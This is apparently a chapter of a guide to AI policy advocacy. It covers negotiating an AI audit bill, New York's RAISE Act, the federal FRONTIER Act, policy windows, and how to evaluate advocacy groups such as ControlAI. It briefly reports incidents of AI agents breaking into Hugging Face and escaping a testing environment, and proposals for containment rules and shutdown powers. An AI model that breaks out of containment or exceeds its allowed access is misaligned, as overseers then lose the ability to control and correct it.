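The EU's Transparency Register is formally voluntary, but European Commissioners and their senior staff will meet only lobbyists who have joined it. Each entry lists the organisation's approximate spending on lobbying and the EU proposals it is trying to influence. An advocate who wants to meet a Commissioner should register before asking.

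## Bargaining over the text and deciding when to accept

Suppose the senator schedules the audit bill for markup. The evening before, her committee's lawyer emails the advocate a new version with lower fines and a later start date. A trade association will drop its opposition if the coalition accepts this text by nine the next morning. The advocate can give a sensible answer only if she worked out weeks earlier which provisions the bill needs, what she would give up in exchange for what, and what would probably happen without a deal.

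### What to defend and what to trade

García Martínez compares a policy to a building and advises advocates to protect the parts that hold it up, without letting an official reject the whole policy over a minor detail. Her example is a price on carbon emissions, which a government can set through a tax or tradable permits. An advocate who strongly prefers one can still leave the choice to others, and win more support by doing so, unless she thinks the other is fundamentally flawed.

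García Martínez also wants advocates to be explicit about which provisions are essential. Allies need to know this, but opponents may then expect the advocate to concede everything else without getting anything in return. An advocate can tell everyone which provisions are essential and still ask for something in exchange for conceding each of the others.

She can sort the audit bill's provisions by imagining each one deleted and asking whether a developer could then hide a dangerous fault. The bill needs, by this test, auditors who can see the model and the developer's own test results, some safeguard against lenient auditors, a reader outside the company, and a consequence for developers that fail. A bill missing any of these could still appear to require audits. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) points out that Illinois's new frontier AI law lets developers choose and pay their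 auditors and sets only vague standards. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He found that a federal draft from June 2026 would give auditors wide access but left unclear what would happen to a developer whose precautions they found inadequate.

The advocate then ranks what is left. In the table, the whole law is worth 100 points to her.

| Concession | Cost to the advocate | What companies gain |
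|---|---|---|
| Start six months later | 3 | Time to find auditors |
| Require the report 15 days before release instead of 30 | 5 | Faster releases |
| Exempt minor updates to an audited model | 6 | Fewer audits |
| Cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million | 20 | Less to lose |

The best first offer is one that matters little to her and a lot to the other side. The shorter deadline is probably a better first offer than the later start, because companies care a great deal about release dates and may give more in return.

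Concessions can also interact. Suppose a developer would earn $20 million by illegally releasing a model a month early, without an audit. If the maximum penalty is a single $1 million fine, the developer still comes out $19 million ahead, but a fine of $1 million a day would total $30 million for the month, more than it earned. The advocate could therefore accept the association's lower figure in exchange for the words "per day".

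### Accept now or wait

Negotiators judge an offer against what they would get without a deal, which Roger Fisher and William Ury, in *Getting to Yes* (1981), called the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. When a bill fails, things seldom stay the same. Bullock gives an example from June 2026, when the US government used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. He expects more improvised decisions of this kind if no law is passed.

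Suppose the advocate values the full audit law at 100, the compromise at 60 and no law at 0. She thinks the compromise has a 90% chance of passing if she accepts it now. If she waits a year, she thinks there is a 35% chance of the full law, a 20% chance that the same compromise comes back and passes, and a 45% chance of no law.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Accept now | 0.90 × 60 | 54 |
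| Wait | 0.35 × 100 + 0.20 × 60 | 47 |

On these numbers she should accept. But suppose the compromise also displaces state laws that she values at 15 points, while the full law would leave them in place. The compromise is then worth 45, so accepting yields 0.90 × 45 = 40.5 and waiting yields 35 + 0.20 × 45 = 44. Waiting is better whenever she values the displaced state laws at more than 10 points.

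The result is also sensitive to the 35%. In the first version, raising it to 42% and lowering the probability of "nothing" by the same seven points makes the two choices equal, and nobody can forecast a legislature that precisely. If she can't tell which choice is better, she might do better to use the remaining hours to get the displacement clause narrowed than to refine the estimate.

### New York's RAISE Act

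State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores faced a choice like this in December 2025 over their RAISE Act, which the New York legislature had passed that June. Governor Kathy Hochul could sign it, veto it or ask for changes. New York governors often ask for changes through a "chapter amendment", in which the governor signs the original bill in return for a promise from legislative leaders to pass agreed changes the following year.

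Early that December, journalists reported that Hochul wanted to replace almost all of the bill's text with the language of California's SB 53. The two sides agreed on a compromise, and she signed the bill later that month, shortly after President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The legislature passed the promised amendment, and Hochul signed it in March 2026.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Agreement of December 2025 |
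|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeated violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
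| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

The companies gained most from the changes. They no longer faced the release ban, the maximum fines fell by 90%, and their duties in New York became much like those in California. Hochul avoided a fight with the industry and got a law she could present as a national model. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline, whereas California generally allows 15 days, and gained an office with some power to make rules. Bullock thinks this power could in theory give the transparency duties more force than California's, though he doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as closely as the US Commerce Department could.

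Whether the sponsors should have accepted depends on how likely a veto was, which nobody outside the governor's office knows. New York's legislature very rarely overrides vetoes, so their alternative was probably to start again in 2026, with the Justice Department now hostile. If the release ban was never going to survive, they also gave up less than it appears from the table. However, they lost a provision central to their original bill, and the amended law adds only moderately to what SB 53 already required of the same companies.

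### The Obernolte-Trahan bargain

The AI industry has mainly wanted preemption from Congress, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a House Democrat who would accept preemption in exchange for safety rules. According to Bullock, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic revealed in April 2026 how capable its Mythos model was at cyberattacks. On 4 June they published the Great American AI Act as a draft for comment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

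Under the draft, frontier developers would publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to independent verifiers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, would license the verifiers and could receive $100 million a year. In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

People disagreed about what that phrase covered. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would leave laws such as Illinois's in force, while DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, said it could displace all three state frontier laws. Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law does rather than what it is called. The Supreme Court did this in 2012 when it struck down a California ban on selling certain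 pork because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same logic, courts might strike down a state rule on children's chatbots if companies could obey it only by retraining their models.

#### Rejecting the draft

Demand Progress organised a letter from more than 130 groups, including the service workers' union SEIU and Public Citizen, asking congressional leaders to reject the draft. According to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, the signers argued that the "patchwork" of conflicting rules companies complained about didn't exist, because states had passed few regulatory AI laws and had deliberately matched them to one another. House Democrats' AI commission also declined to support the draft. In House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026), its members wrote that many of the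 organisations they had consulted thought the text couldn't even serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

Anton Leicht, who admits he liked the draft, thought that safety groups had rejected it too readily. He writes in *The Flood* that they bet on getting better offers as public concern grew, and on the broad alliance that beat the 2025 ban on state AI laws. Most of their partners in that alliance, such as unions and child-safety groups, would never trade state powers for rules on catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with pictures of a vigil for dead children. Leicht concedes that the draft was very unlikely to pass anyway, but he complains that the next politician, who may care about frontier safety and be willing to make hard trades, now expects to be attacked for proposing one.

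Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project gave the usual reply that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". This reply is weaker than it sounds for existing frontier laws. Bullock notes that the draft copied some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word and added the power to set minimum standards, which California lacks. Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms.

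The reply is much stronger for laws that states haven't written yet. States have passed frontier AI rules far more easily than Congress has, and a freeze would have covered 2027 to 2029, when the risks may be more obvious. For this reason, Bullock judged the draft harmful on balance as written, though he called it the best federal framework so far. He would have accepted a one-to-one trade in which federal audits and incident reports replaced the state versions and other state laws survived.

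#### The July bill

Trahan and Obernolte moved close to that trade. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, with four co-sponsors, two from each party. One co-sponsor, Scott Peters, says in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that he had backed the draft so that they could develop a better bill.

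The bill's duties rise with the size of the developer. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), any developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks. A developer that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also need a safety framework and an annual audit of its compliance. At $10 billion, a licensed verifier would continuously assess whether the precautions are good enough. The bill also sets revenue thresholds. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for 45 days, and no other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. That limit would prevent another episode like the one in June, at least if officials gave catastrophic risk as their reason.

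In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency, audits or incident reporting about catastrophic risk from frontier models. Laws protecting children, rules on how people use AI, and generally applicable laws would stand. The summary lists SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law as the clause's targets, so the clause appears to cover laws already in force despite the word "new".

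ARI welcomed the changes but wanted others. Its president, Brad Carson, objected in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that preemption would start immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines partly support his objection. Under the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the rules for licensing verifiers would be due 180 days after enactment, and large developers would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, state duties could lapse that day, and the main federal duties might not begin until 1 March 2028.

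Carson also pointed out that preemption no longer had an end date. The sponsors had made the clause much narrower but permanent, so critics who wanted it to be both narrow and temporary got only the first. Some people missed this change. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah's Doug Fiefia was still criticising a three-year provision in December. Carson's third objection was to the test for acceptable risk, under which a risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Developers would be the first to apply this test, and they have an interest in the result.

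Others were warmer. *What They're Saying*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes Bullock calling the bill by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, and Leicht calling it "actually worth going for". To answer Carson's first objection, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on audits, proposed keeping state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. An office collecting praise for its own bill will leave out the harshest comments, but several of the people it quoted had criticised the June text.

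Both sides can cite the July bill as evidence that their approach worked. The groups that rejected the draft made broad preemption politically harder, and those that sent in comments gave the sponsors wording to replace it. No public evidence shows which mattered more. The improvement counts against the strongest version of Leicht's worry, since the attack on Trahan didn't drive her away from the subject.

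#### After the election

| Version | Main safety provisions | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Frameworks, incident reports, licensed verifiers | Three-year bar on laws specifically regulating AI development |
| July bill | The same in more detail, plus emergency orders | Permanent bar on new duties in three areas |
| November outline | Wider incident reporting, and audits of AI systems that help to build their successors | Only weaker state laws give way |

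The House referred the July bill to two committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after that. Trahan published the November outline after Democrats won both chambers. She had not released the full text by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a report that Trahan may go ahead without him. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

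The groups that waited have been offered good terms so far. But the value of an offer also depends on its chance of becoming law, and the new outline may be less likely to pass than the July bill. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, so they need at least four Republicans to end debate. If the president vetoes the bill, they need about 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House to override him.

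The November outline also gives the industry much less reason to support the bill. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said that companies want one consistent standard and that preemption isn't an objective in itself. A floor that every state can exceed doesn't give them one standard. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center answered that a federal law as strong as the best state laws would produce much the same consistency. He may be right, but Congress would then have to pass the strongest rules in the country with less industry support.

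### When a window opens

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation of why proposals wait for years and then move in weeks. He described three streams that run mostly independently: problems that officials notice, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, such as elections and public mood. A policy window opens when an event lets somebody join the three. It soon closes, perhaps because officials feel they have dealt with the problem, lose interest, or find that nobody has a proposal ready.

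Incidents created at least two opportunities for AI policy advocates in 2026. Trahan joined the negotiation in spring because of Mythos. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act that week and mentioned an escape from a testing environment when she did. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that another co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted a markup in September and new language on keeping AI systems contained.

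In mid-September ten House members from both parties, including Trahan and Obernolte, asked House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. They called the recent incidents warning shots. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported that they pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills. That week Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled Thursday's votes, and the House left a day early for a recess that ran through the election.

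In Kingdon's terms, the problem was vivid and at least one detailed policy existed, but the politics were unfavorable. The president had called the fears a hoax that Monday, and the members facing re-election wanted to go home. The letter's breadth may also have hurt, because leaders can't schedule dozens of bills. The eight weeks between the bill's introduction and the recess included most of August, when Congress hardly meets. A sponsor who needs a committee vote after an incident also has to check how long Congress will be in session.

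Kingdon's theory explains past cases better than it predicts new ones, since people usually identify a policy window by the law that passed during it. The theory still gives advocates a good reason to finish the list of trades early, because a window shortens the time for bargaining. It may also tempt an advocate to accept a clause she would otherwise have refused.

### What advocates can lose after a law passes

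Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, aimed mainly at discrimination by automated systems, and postponed its start from February to June 2026. xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires companies to give notice. The privacy centre that Butler runs said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Because of the postponement, opponents were attacking a law that nobody had yet seen working. Otherwise it would have been in force for about three months when Polis signed the replacement. RAISE has run a similar risk because its start was moved to 2027, and Congress could still displace it.

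Officials can also narrow a law through rules and guidance. The FRONTIER Act would let the new under secretary raise, but not lower, the computing power and spending thresholds that determine which developers it covers. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law, and officials would need Congress to bring them back in. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary, and Bullock notes that the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

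Money is another weak point. When Congress authorises $100 million a year for an office, it only permits the spending. Appropriators must then provide the money each year, and can provide less or none. An office without staff will miss its deadlines, and a duty that depends on the office's rules may never take effect.

The advocate can guard against some of this while she is still bargaining. Her bill could define an independent auditor, with that definition applying until the agency issues a better one. It could let officials raise or lower thresholds, and it could fund the office with a fee on developers. If it has to displace state laws, it could do so only when the federal rules take effect. A company that intends to comply loses little by agreeing to these clauses, so she should ask for them while it still wants something from her.

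## Judging whether advocacy worked

Suppose the audit bill becomes law with the two-year rule on consulting fees intact, after the sheriffs' association won over one undecided senator and a group of small software firms won over the other. If the bill needed both votes, it would have failed without either group, so each can truthfully tell its donors that it made the difference. A donor who added up these claims would count the same law twice. If a third senator had been ready to replace either of the two, neither group made a difference on its own.

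### Why credit is hard to assign

In 2011, the political scientist Steven Teles and the policy analyst Mark Schmitt compared two American campaigns in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Advocates of health care reform worked for decades before succeeding in 2010. Anyone who judged their campaign in 1995, after a bad defeat in the early 1990s, would have called it a failure. Advocates of tradable limits on carbon emissions had worked for more than a decade, with the backing of large companies and the help of Al Gore's Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference in outcome may have been mainly luck.

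A group that tries to stop bills will have trouble showing that it succeeded, because most bills die whether or not anybody opposes them. When a committee chair quietly drops a bill, there is also no vote to study. The groups that opposed the federal AI draft of June 2026 can't show that they stopped it, because even Leicht thought it was very unlikely to pass.

Tactics also become less effective as more people use them. Teles and Schmitt give the example of flooding Congress with phone calls, which was an effective way to show mass support until everyone did it. An evaluation that correctly explains why one campaign won may therefore be a poor guide to the next.

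#### How often campaigns fail

For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008) followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington. They chose the issues at random, which Leech and Pfaff say no other study had done. Researchers who choose their own cases tend to pick famous fights, and random selection avoids this. According to AlterNet's *In-Depth Study Shows that the Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block*, the team tracked the issues from 1999 to 2002 and added up each group's members, budget, staff, hired lobbyists and political spending.

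About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, but when policy did change, the change tended to be large. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts, according to a summary of the book on Chicago Reference. If that figure is the share of variance explained, the correlation between resources and success was below about 0.22, the square root of 0.05.

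Money may still matter despite these results. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that the two sides' resources largely cancel out, but a small top tier of groups still gets much of what it wants. Rich groups may also have won their most important victories years earlier and now need only preserve existing law. Money also buys a place in the debate. A Cato Institute review of the book notes that the concerns of the poor were missing from the congressional agenda, so a study of issues with active lobbyists would largely miss them.

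Because failure is so common, one result is weak evidence of a group's skill. Imagine that half of all advocacy groups are skilled and win 50% of their campaigns, and the other half are weak and win 30%. For a funder who knows nothing else about a group, one failure would lower the chance that it is skilled from 50% to 42%, and one success would instead raise it to 63%. Five independent failures in a row would lower it to 16%. But few small groups last for five campaigns, and campaigns in the same Congress often fail for the same reason.

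### Judging the advocates

Teles and Schmitt conclude that funders should judge advocates over the long run rather than by single campaigns. They recommend asking whether a group changes course when a tactic stops working, whether officials and other groups rely on it, and whether it helps the rest of its field. For example, high staff turnover may be a good sign if a group trains young people whom larger organisations then hire. They also recommend judging a funder's grants together, so that one large success can make up for many failures.

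"The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy" warns against trusting plans with neat interim goals. A small reform, such as a state law meant as a step towards a national one, can instead persuade politicians that they have dealt with the problem, exhaust the reform's supporters and alert its opponents. The paper compares a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who combines unreliable reports from people she knows well.

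In Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compares advocacy to a revolver with 20,000 chambers that somebody spins every day. The advocate supplies the bullet, but when it fires depends mostly on chance. At that rate the average wait would be about 55 years. Even if an opportunity had a 10% chance of arising each year, a group that lasted two years would have only a 19% chance of seeing one, compared with 65% for a group that lasted ten. Teles adds that a group with a terrible strategy can still pass a bill if it is lucky.

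Teles and Schmitt don't really address the drawbacks of this approach. If evaluation depends on a funder's trained judgement, a rejected group can't easily show that the judgement was wrong, and a funder may mistake familiarity for quality. Other evaluators have suggested partial remedies that make a funder's reasons easier to challenge. One, replying in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, asks clients to state their assumptions about how change will happen, then returns to see which were wrong. *Assessing Advocacy*, also published there, offers a checklist of nine conditions, including effective champions and good timing, to use alongside expert judgement.

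### From meetings to company conduct

An evaluator can follow the audit proposal through five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | 60 meetings with Senate staff | Aides are polite to everyone, and a group can raise the number by visiting offices with no say |
| Public positions | 12 senators sign a statement | Signing is cheap, and some of the 12 may have agreed already |
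| Text adopted | The two-year rule is in the law | Another group may have proposed the same rule, or the committee may have removed something more important in exchange |
| Enforcement | The agency fines one developer | A year without fines can mean that everybody complies or that nobody checks |
| Company conduct | A developer delays a model to fix a fault that auditors found | Its own staff might have found the fault, or it may have moved risky work outside the law's scope |

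Meetings are easy to count and largely under the group's control, but they matter only if they make something later in the table more likely. A change in company conduct is what the advocate wants, but it may come years after the grant ends, and it will have many other causes. For instance, the signers of the White House Accord promised some steps they were already taking.

A funder who pays for one kind of evidence will get more of it. Teles warns about figures such as report downloads and retweets, which groups collect because funders want numbers. Policy gains can also be lost after a law passes. Teles and Schmitt cite the US Tax Reform Act of 1986, which looked historic when it passed but was gradually undone.

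### ControlAI's 125 signatures

In the most detailed public assessment of an AI safety campaign, lgonza and a co-writer compare how fast ControlAI's parliamentary campaign and eight other British campaigns collected politicians' support. Both writers belong to a group allied with ControlAI. The rates below are recalculated from their totals.

| Campaign | What it counted | Time | Per year | Parliamentary staff | Per staff member per year |
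|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians who signed a statement on AI | 16 months | 94 | About 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | 246 MPs and peers who backed a climate and nature bill | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs who backed a referendum on EU membership | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask | 412 MPs who signed a motion for a climate law | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |
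| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 signers of letters against net zero policies | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2, informal | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 MPs in its caucus at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Results UK | 375 members of parliamentary groups on aid | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 | 1–2 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors who signed a pledge | 2 months | Not comparable | 1–3 | Not comparable |
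| Greenpeace Climate Vote | 223,737 voters who made a pledge | 12 months | Not comparable | Unknown | Not comparable |

The arithmetic behind ControlAI's main figures is right. A total of 125 over 16 months is about 94 a year, or 31 for each of three staff. But the ranking depends heavily on who is counted in the comparison.

Of ControlAI's 125 signatories, 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The other 93 were divided almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs, or some 35 a year. Zero Hour also recruited about 35 MPs a year, 192 in total, and the People's Pledge recruited 87 in one year. ControlAI recruited about 12 MPs per staff member per year, compared with 17 to 29 for the People's Pledge and 17 to 35 for Zero Hour. Peers should count for something, because they can start debates and amend bills, but the claim that ControlAI was unusually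 efficient depends on including them and members of the devolved legislatures.

The three staff were also only part of ControlAI, which had 9 to 15 employees. Dividing the number of signatories by all employees gives 6 to 10 per employee per year. This understates how productive the lobbying was, because some employees worked on other countries or on publicity, though the publicity may have helped the three get meetings.

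The choice of period also favours ControlAI. A new campaign can start with the politicians who are easiest to persuade, while Results UK's average covers 40 years, during which many members retired or lost their seats. And if the count begins at the start of December 2024, when ControlAI sent its first emails, the campaign had lasted 17 months and recruited about 88 people a year.

#### The 48.5% conversion rate

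Of the politicians who met with ControlAI and did not already support its campaign, 48.5% signed after the meeting, according to lgonza and a co-writer. The rate leaves out those who signed by email or before the meeting began. ControlAI reported more than 160 meetings. If each was with a different politician who had not yet signed, about 78 signatures would have come from meetings and 47 from elsewhere. The rate also leaves out everyone who ignored or refused an invitation. If one invitation in five led to a meeting, the campaign would have won over about 10% of the people it invited.

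#### What the politicians committed to

The comparison mixes commitments of very different strength. Signing a Commons motion or joining a caucus takes little commitment from an MP. The writers rate ControlAI's request as highly demanding because the subject was new and somewhat controversial. But MPs who signed the statement were asking the government to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation", which is a fairly safe request for the government's own MPs. Zero Hour asked MPs to back a particular bill, which is at least as demanding.

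The strongest evidence for ControlAI's influence is that its issue was new to Parliament. Every other campaign began with an issue that Parliament already knew, and several had help from insiders or celebrities, while ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts. Another argument is that ControlAI must have been the main cause because lawmakers elsewhere had not acknowledged extinction risk so strongly. That is reasonable for the signatures, since the politicians signed ControlAI's own text after it contacted them. The case is weaker for concern about AI in general. By mid-2026, about 7% of the US Congress had spoken publicly about such risks, roughly the same share as the British MPs who had signed. The comparison is imperfect because speaking is easier than signing and several groups were lobbying Congress, but some British MPs would probably have raised the subject without ControlAI.

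ControlAI recruited supporters quickly for a small group working on an unfamiliar subject. The claim that its outreach is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk needs evidence that the signatures influence policy.

### What followed the signatures

The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk in January 2026. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment that ControlAI had helped to draft to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would have let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency that threatened lives, essential services or national security. It would have required data centres to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises, and allowed them to challenge an order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill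 switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Eleven MPs from three parties backed the amendment.

The Commons did not add the power. On 16 June MPs voted on at most three proposals from other parties and backbenchers, and rejected one of them, on digital sovereignty, by 255 to 77 (Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)). In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the Lords (TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government rejected the idea, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026)).

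That month Sobel also introduced a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill's definition covers AI that can seriously damage national security by making the authorities ineffective. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the ban, and that the government replied that it was not the right approach. A ban is a much bigger request than the original statement, so the letter suggests that some supporters had become more committed. But the July break-in at Hugging Face may have done more than the advocacy to change their minds.

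On 19 October the government proposed its own AI amendment to the cyber security bill, to help it find out how AI-related incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Commentators disagreed about its reach. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Miller's *Cyber security* describes a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller is not a neutral observer, since his company monitors such agents. He reports that in the Commons debate in late November, a senior MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and the minister said he might have to write to her.

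On 30 November, the bill was not yet law but the government still planned to pass it, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026).

#### Who deserves credit for the government's clause

Sobel's amendment would have required a report on the causes of AI emergencies, and the government's clause is also about causes. ControlAI could point to this similarity, but Miller says the Hugging Face break-in is widely seen as the reason for the clause, and the break-in would also explain the focus on causes. Many other people were trying to change the bill. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the government proposed 64 amendments, Lord Holmes proposed 48, and Lord Tarassenko sought legal powers for the AI Security Institute.

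Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AI was at a tipping point. He read from an AI Security Institute letter and credited his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, with greatly improving everyone's understanding, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He also said a cyber attack on the welfare department had used AI tools. The department announced the disruption on 27 November, more than five weeks after the government proposed its clause, so the attack can't have prompted the clause.

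ControlAI probably helped make the subject familiar in both houses, but it did not get the shutdown power. The July break-in is the more likely cause of the weaker clause. An evaluator could learn more by asking civil servants when they began drafting the clause. If they started in the spring, the break-in can't have been the original reason for it.

### The Center for AI Policy

Green-Lowe's group, the Center for AI Policy, worked in Washington from 2023 to 2025. It wanted Congress to set up licensing for the most powerful AI systems, with independent audits and emergency powers, and it drafted smaller bills on whistleblowers, cyber security and planning for frontier AI. In two years its staff held more than 406 meetings with congressional aides, or about four a week. They also held eight briefings that reached over 150 aides and an event where researchers demonstrated AI dangers to officials,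 including Representative Bill Foster.

The group's former staff claim some results closer to policy change. They say three offices accepted its edits to draft bills. The edits gave a safety office more power, protected safety officials' finances from interference, and moved duties to agencies better able to carry them out. The group endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in press releases. It also endorsed two candidates for Congress. One of them, Tom Kean Jr., later questioned AI executives in a letter with wording similar to the group's candidate questionnaire. But a former employee who published this list conceded that nobody really knows what the group achieved.

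The Center for AI Policy closed when it couldn't raise enough money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it several grants, but most other large funders of AI safety work had not. Its supporters say funders set too high a standard for advocacy, have few advocates on their own staff, and prefer projects with quick, visible results. A former employee estimates that direct advocacy gets about $20 million a year, or 2.5% of the roughly $800 million spent on AI safety. He considers a range of 1 to 15% likely, or $8 million to $120 million, based partly on guesses about private grants.

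Besides the risks of partisanship and premature laws, sceptics worry that one group's meetings can use up officials' patience with the whole field. People who knew the funders told the former employee that the group's own failings mattered more than any dislike of advocacy. It had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about direction, and two founding members left early. Hearing this changed his mind somewhat. He adds that nobody he consulted for his essay about the closed organisation thought it had done net harm, but people who agreed to help him may be less critical than others.

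One reader suspected that funders with links to AI companies were reluctant to pay for pressure on those companies. Another replied that this doesn't explain why almost every other funder declined too. Funders seldom publish their reasons for refusing a grant, so the public record can't settle the question.

Two years was too short to judge the group by whether Congress passed its licensing bill. The management problems, however, were a legitimate reason for doubt and the kind of evidence Teles and Schmitt recommend. A funder could reasonably have refused this group and paid somebody else to do the same work. The former employee says that after the closure no group was developing bills of similar ambition, so the refusals seem to have left that work undone.

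#### What a funder could have measured

The accepted edits were the easiest claim to check. A funder could have compared the drafts before and after, then asked each office whether anyone else had suggested the change. Three edits from 406 meetings is about one for every 135. One edit could justify two years of meetings if the bill was important, but very few meetings if it had no chance of passing.

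The funder could also have called a random sample of the aides six months after their meetings and asked which outsiders they consulted on AI, without mentioning the group first. If 10 out of 40 had named the group, the estimated share for all the aides would be 25%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The funder could also have asked the offices that learned from Green-Lowe about the gap in whistleblower law what happened next. To learn whether the group had crowded out others, the funder could have asked aides whether they had refused a later meeting because they had already heard enough about AI safety.

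None of this would have shown whether the group would matter in a crisis, which was much of its purpose. But it would have cost only a small part of a year's grant, and supporters and critics would now have more evidence to argue from.

### A procedure for an outside evaluator

An evaluator who wants to judge the audit campaign should start before it does, and the group should not choose her interviewees.

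1. Get the group's theory in writing. It should name the decision, the people who control it, and why the group's work would change what they do. "Raise awareness in Congress" is too vague to fail.
2. Record dated predictions, with probabilities. The group might give a 40% chance that the committee holds a hearing by March, and a 15% chance if the group did nothing. The second number is a guess, but it states how much difference the group expects to make. Ask an informed outsider for both numbers too.
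3. Keep records as events happen, including drafts, emails and changes of plan. The group may change its theory, but it should date the new version and keep the old one.
4. Interview officials, including some who refused to help. Ask where a clause came from before mentioning the group, because a polite official will readily agree that a visitor was useful.
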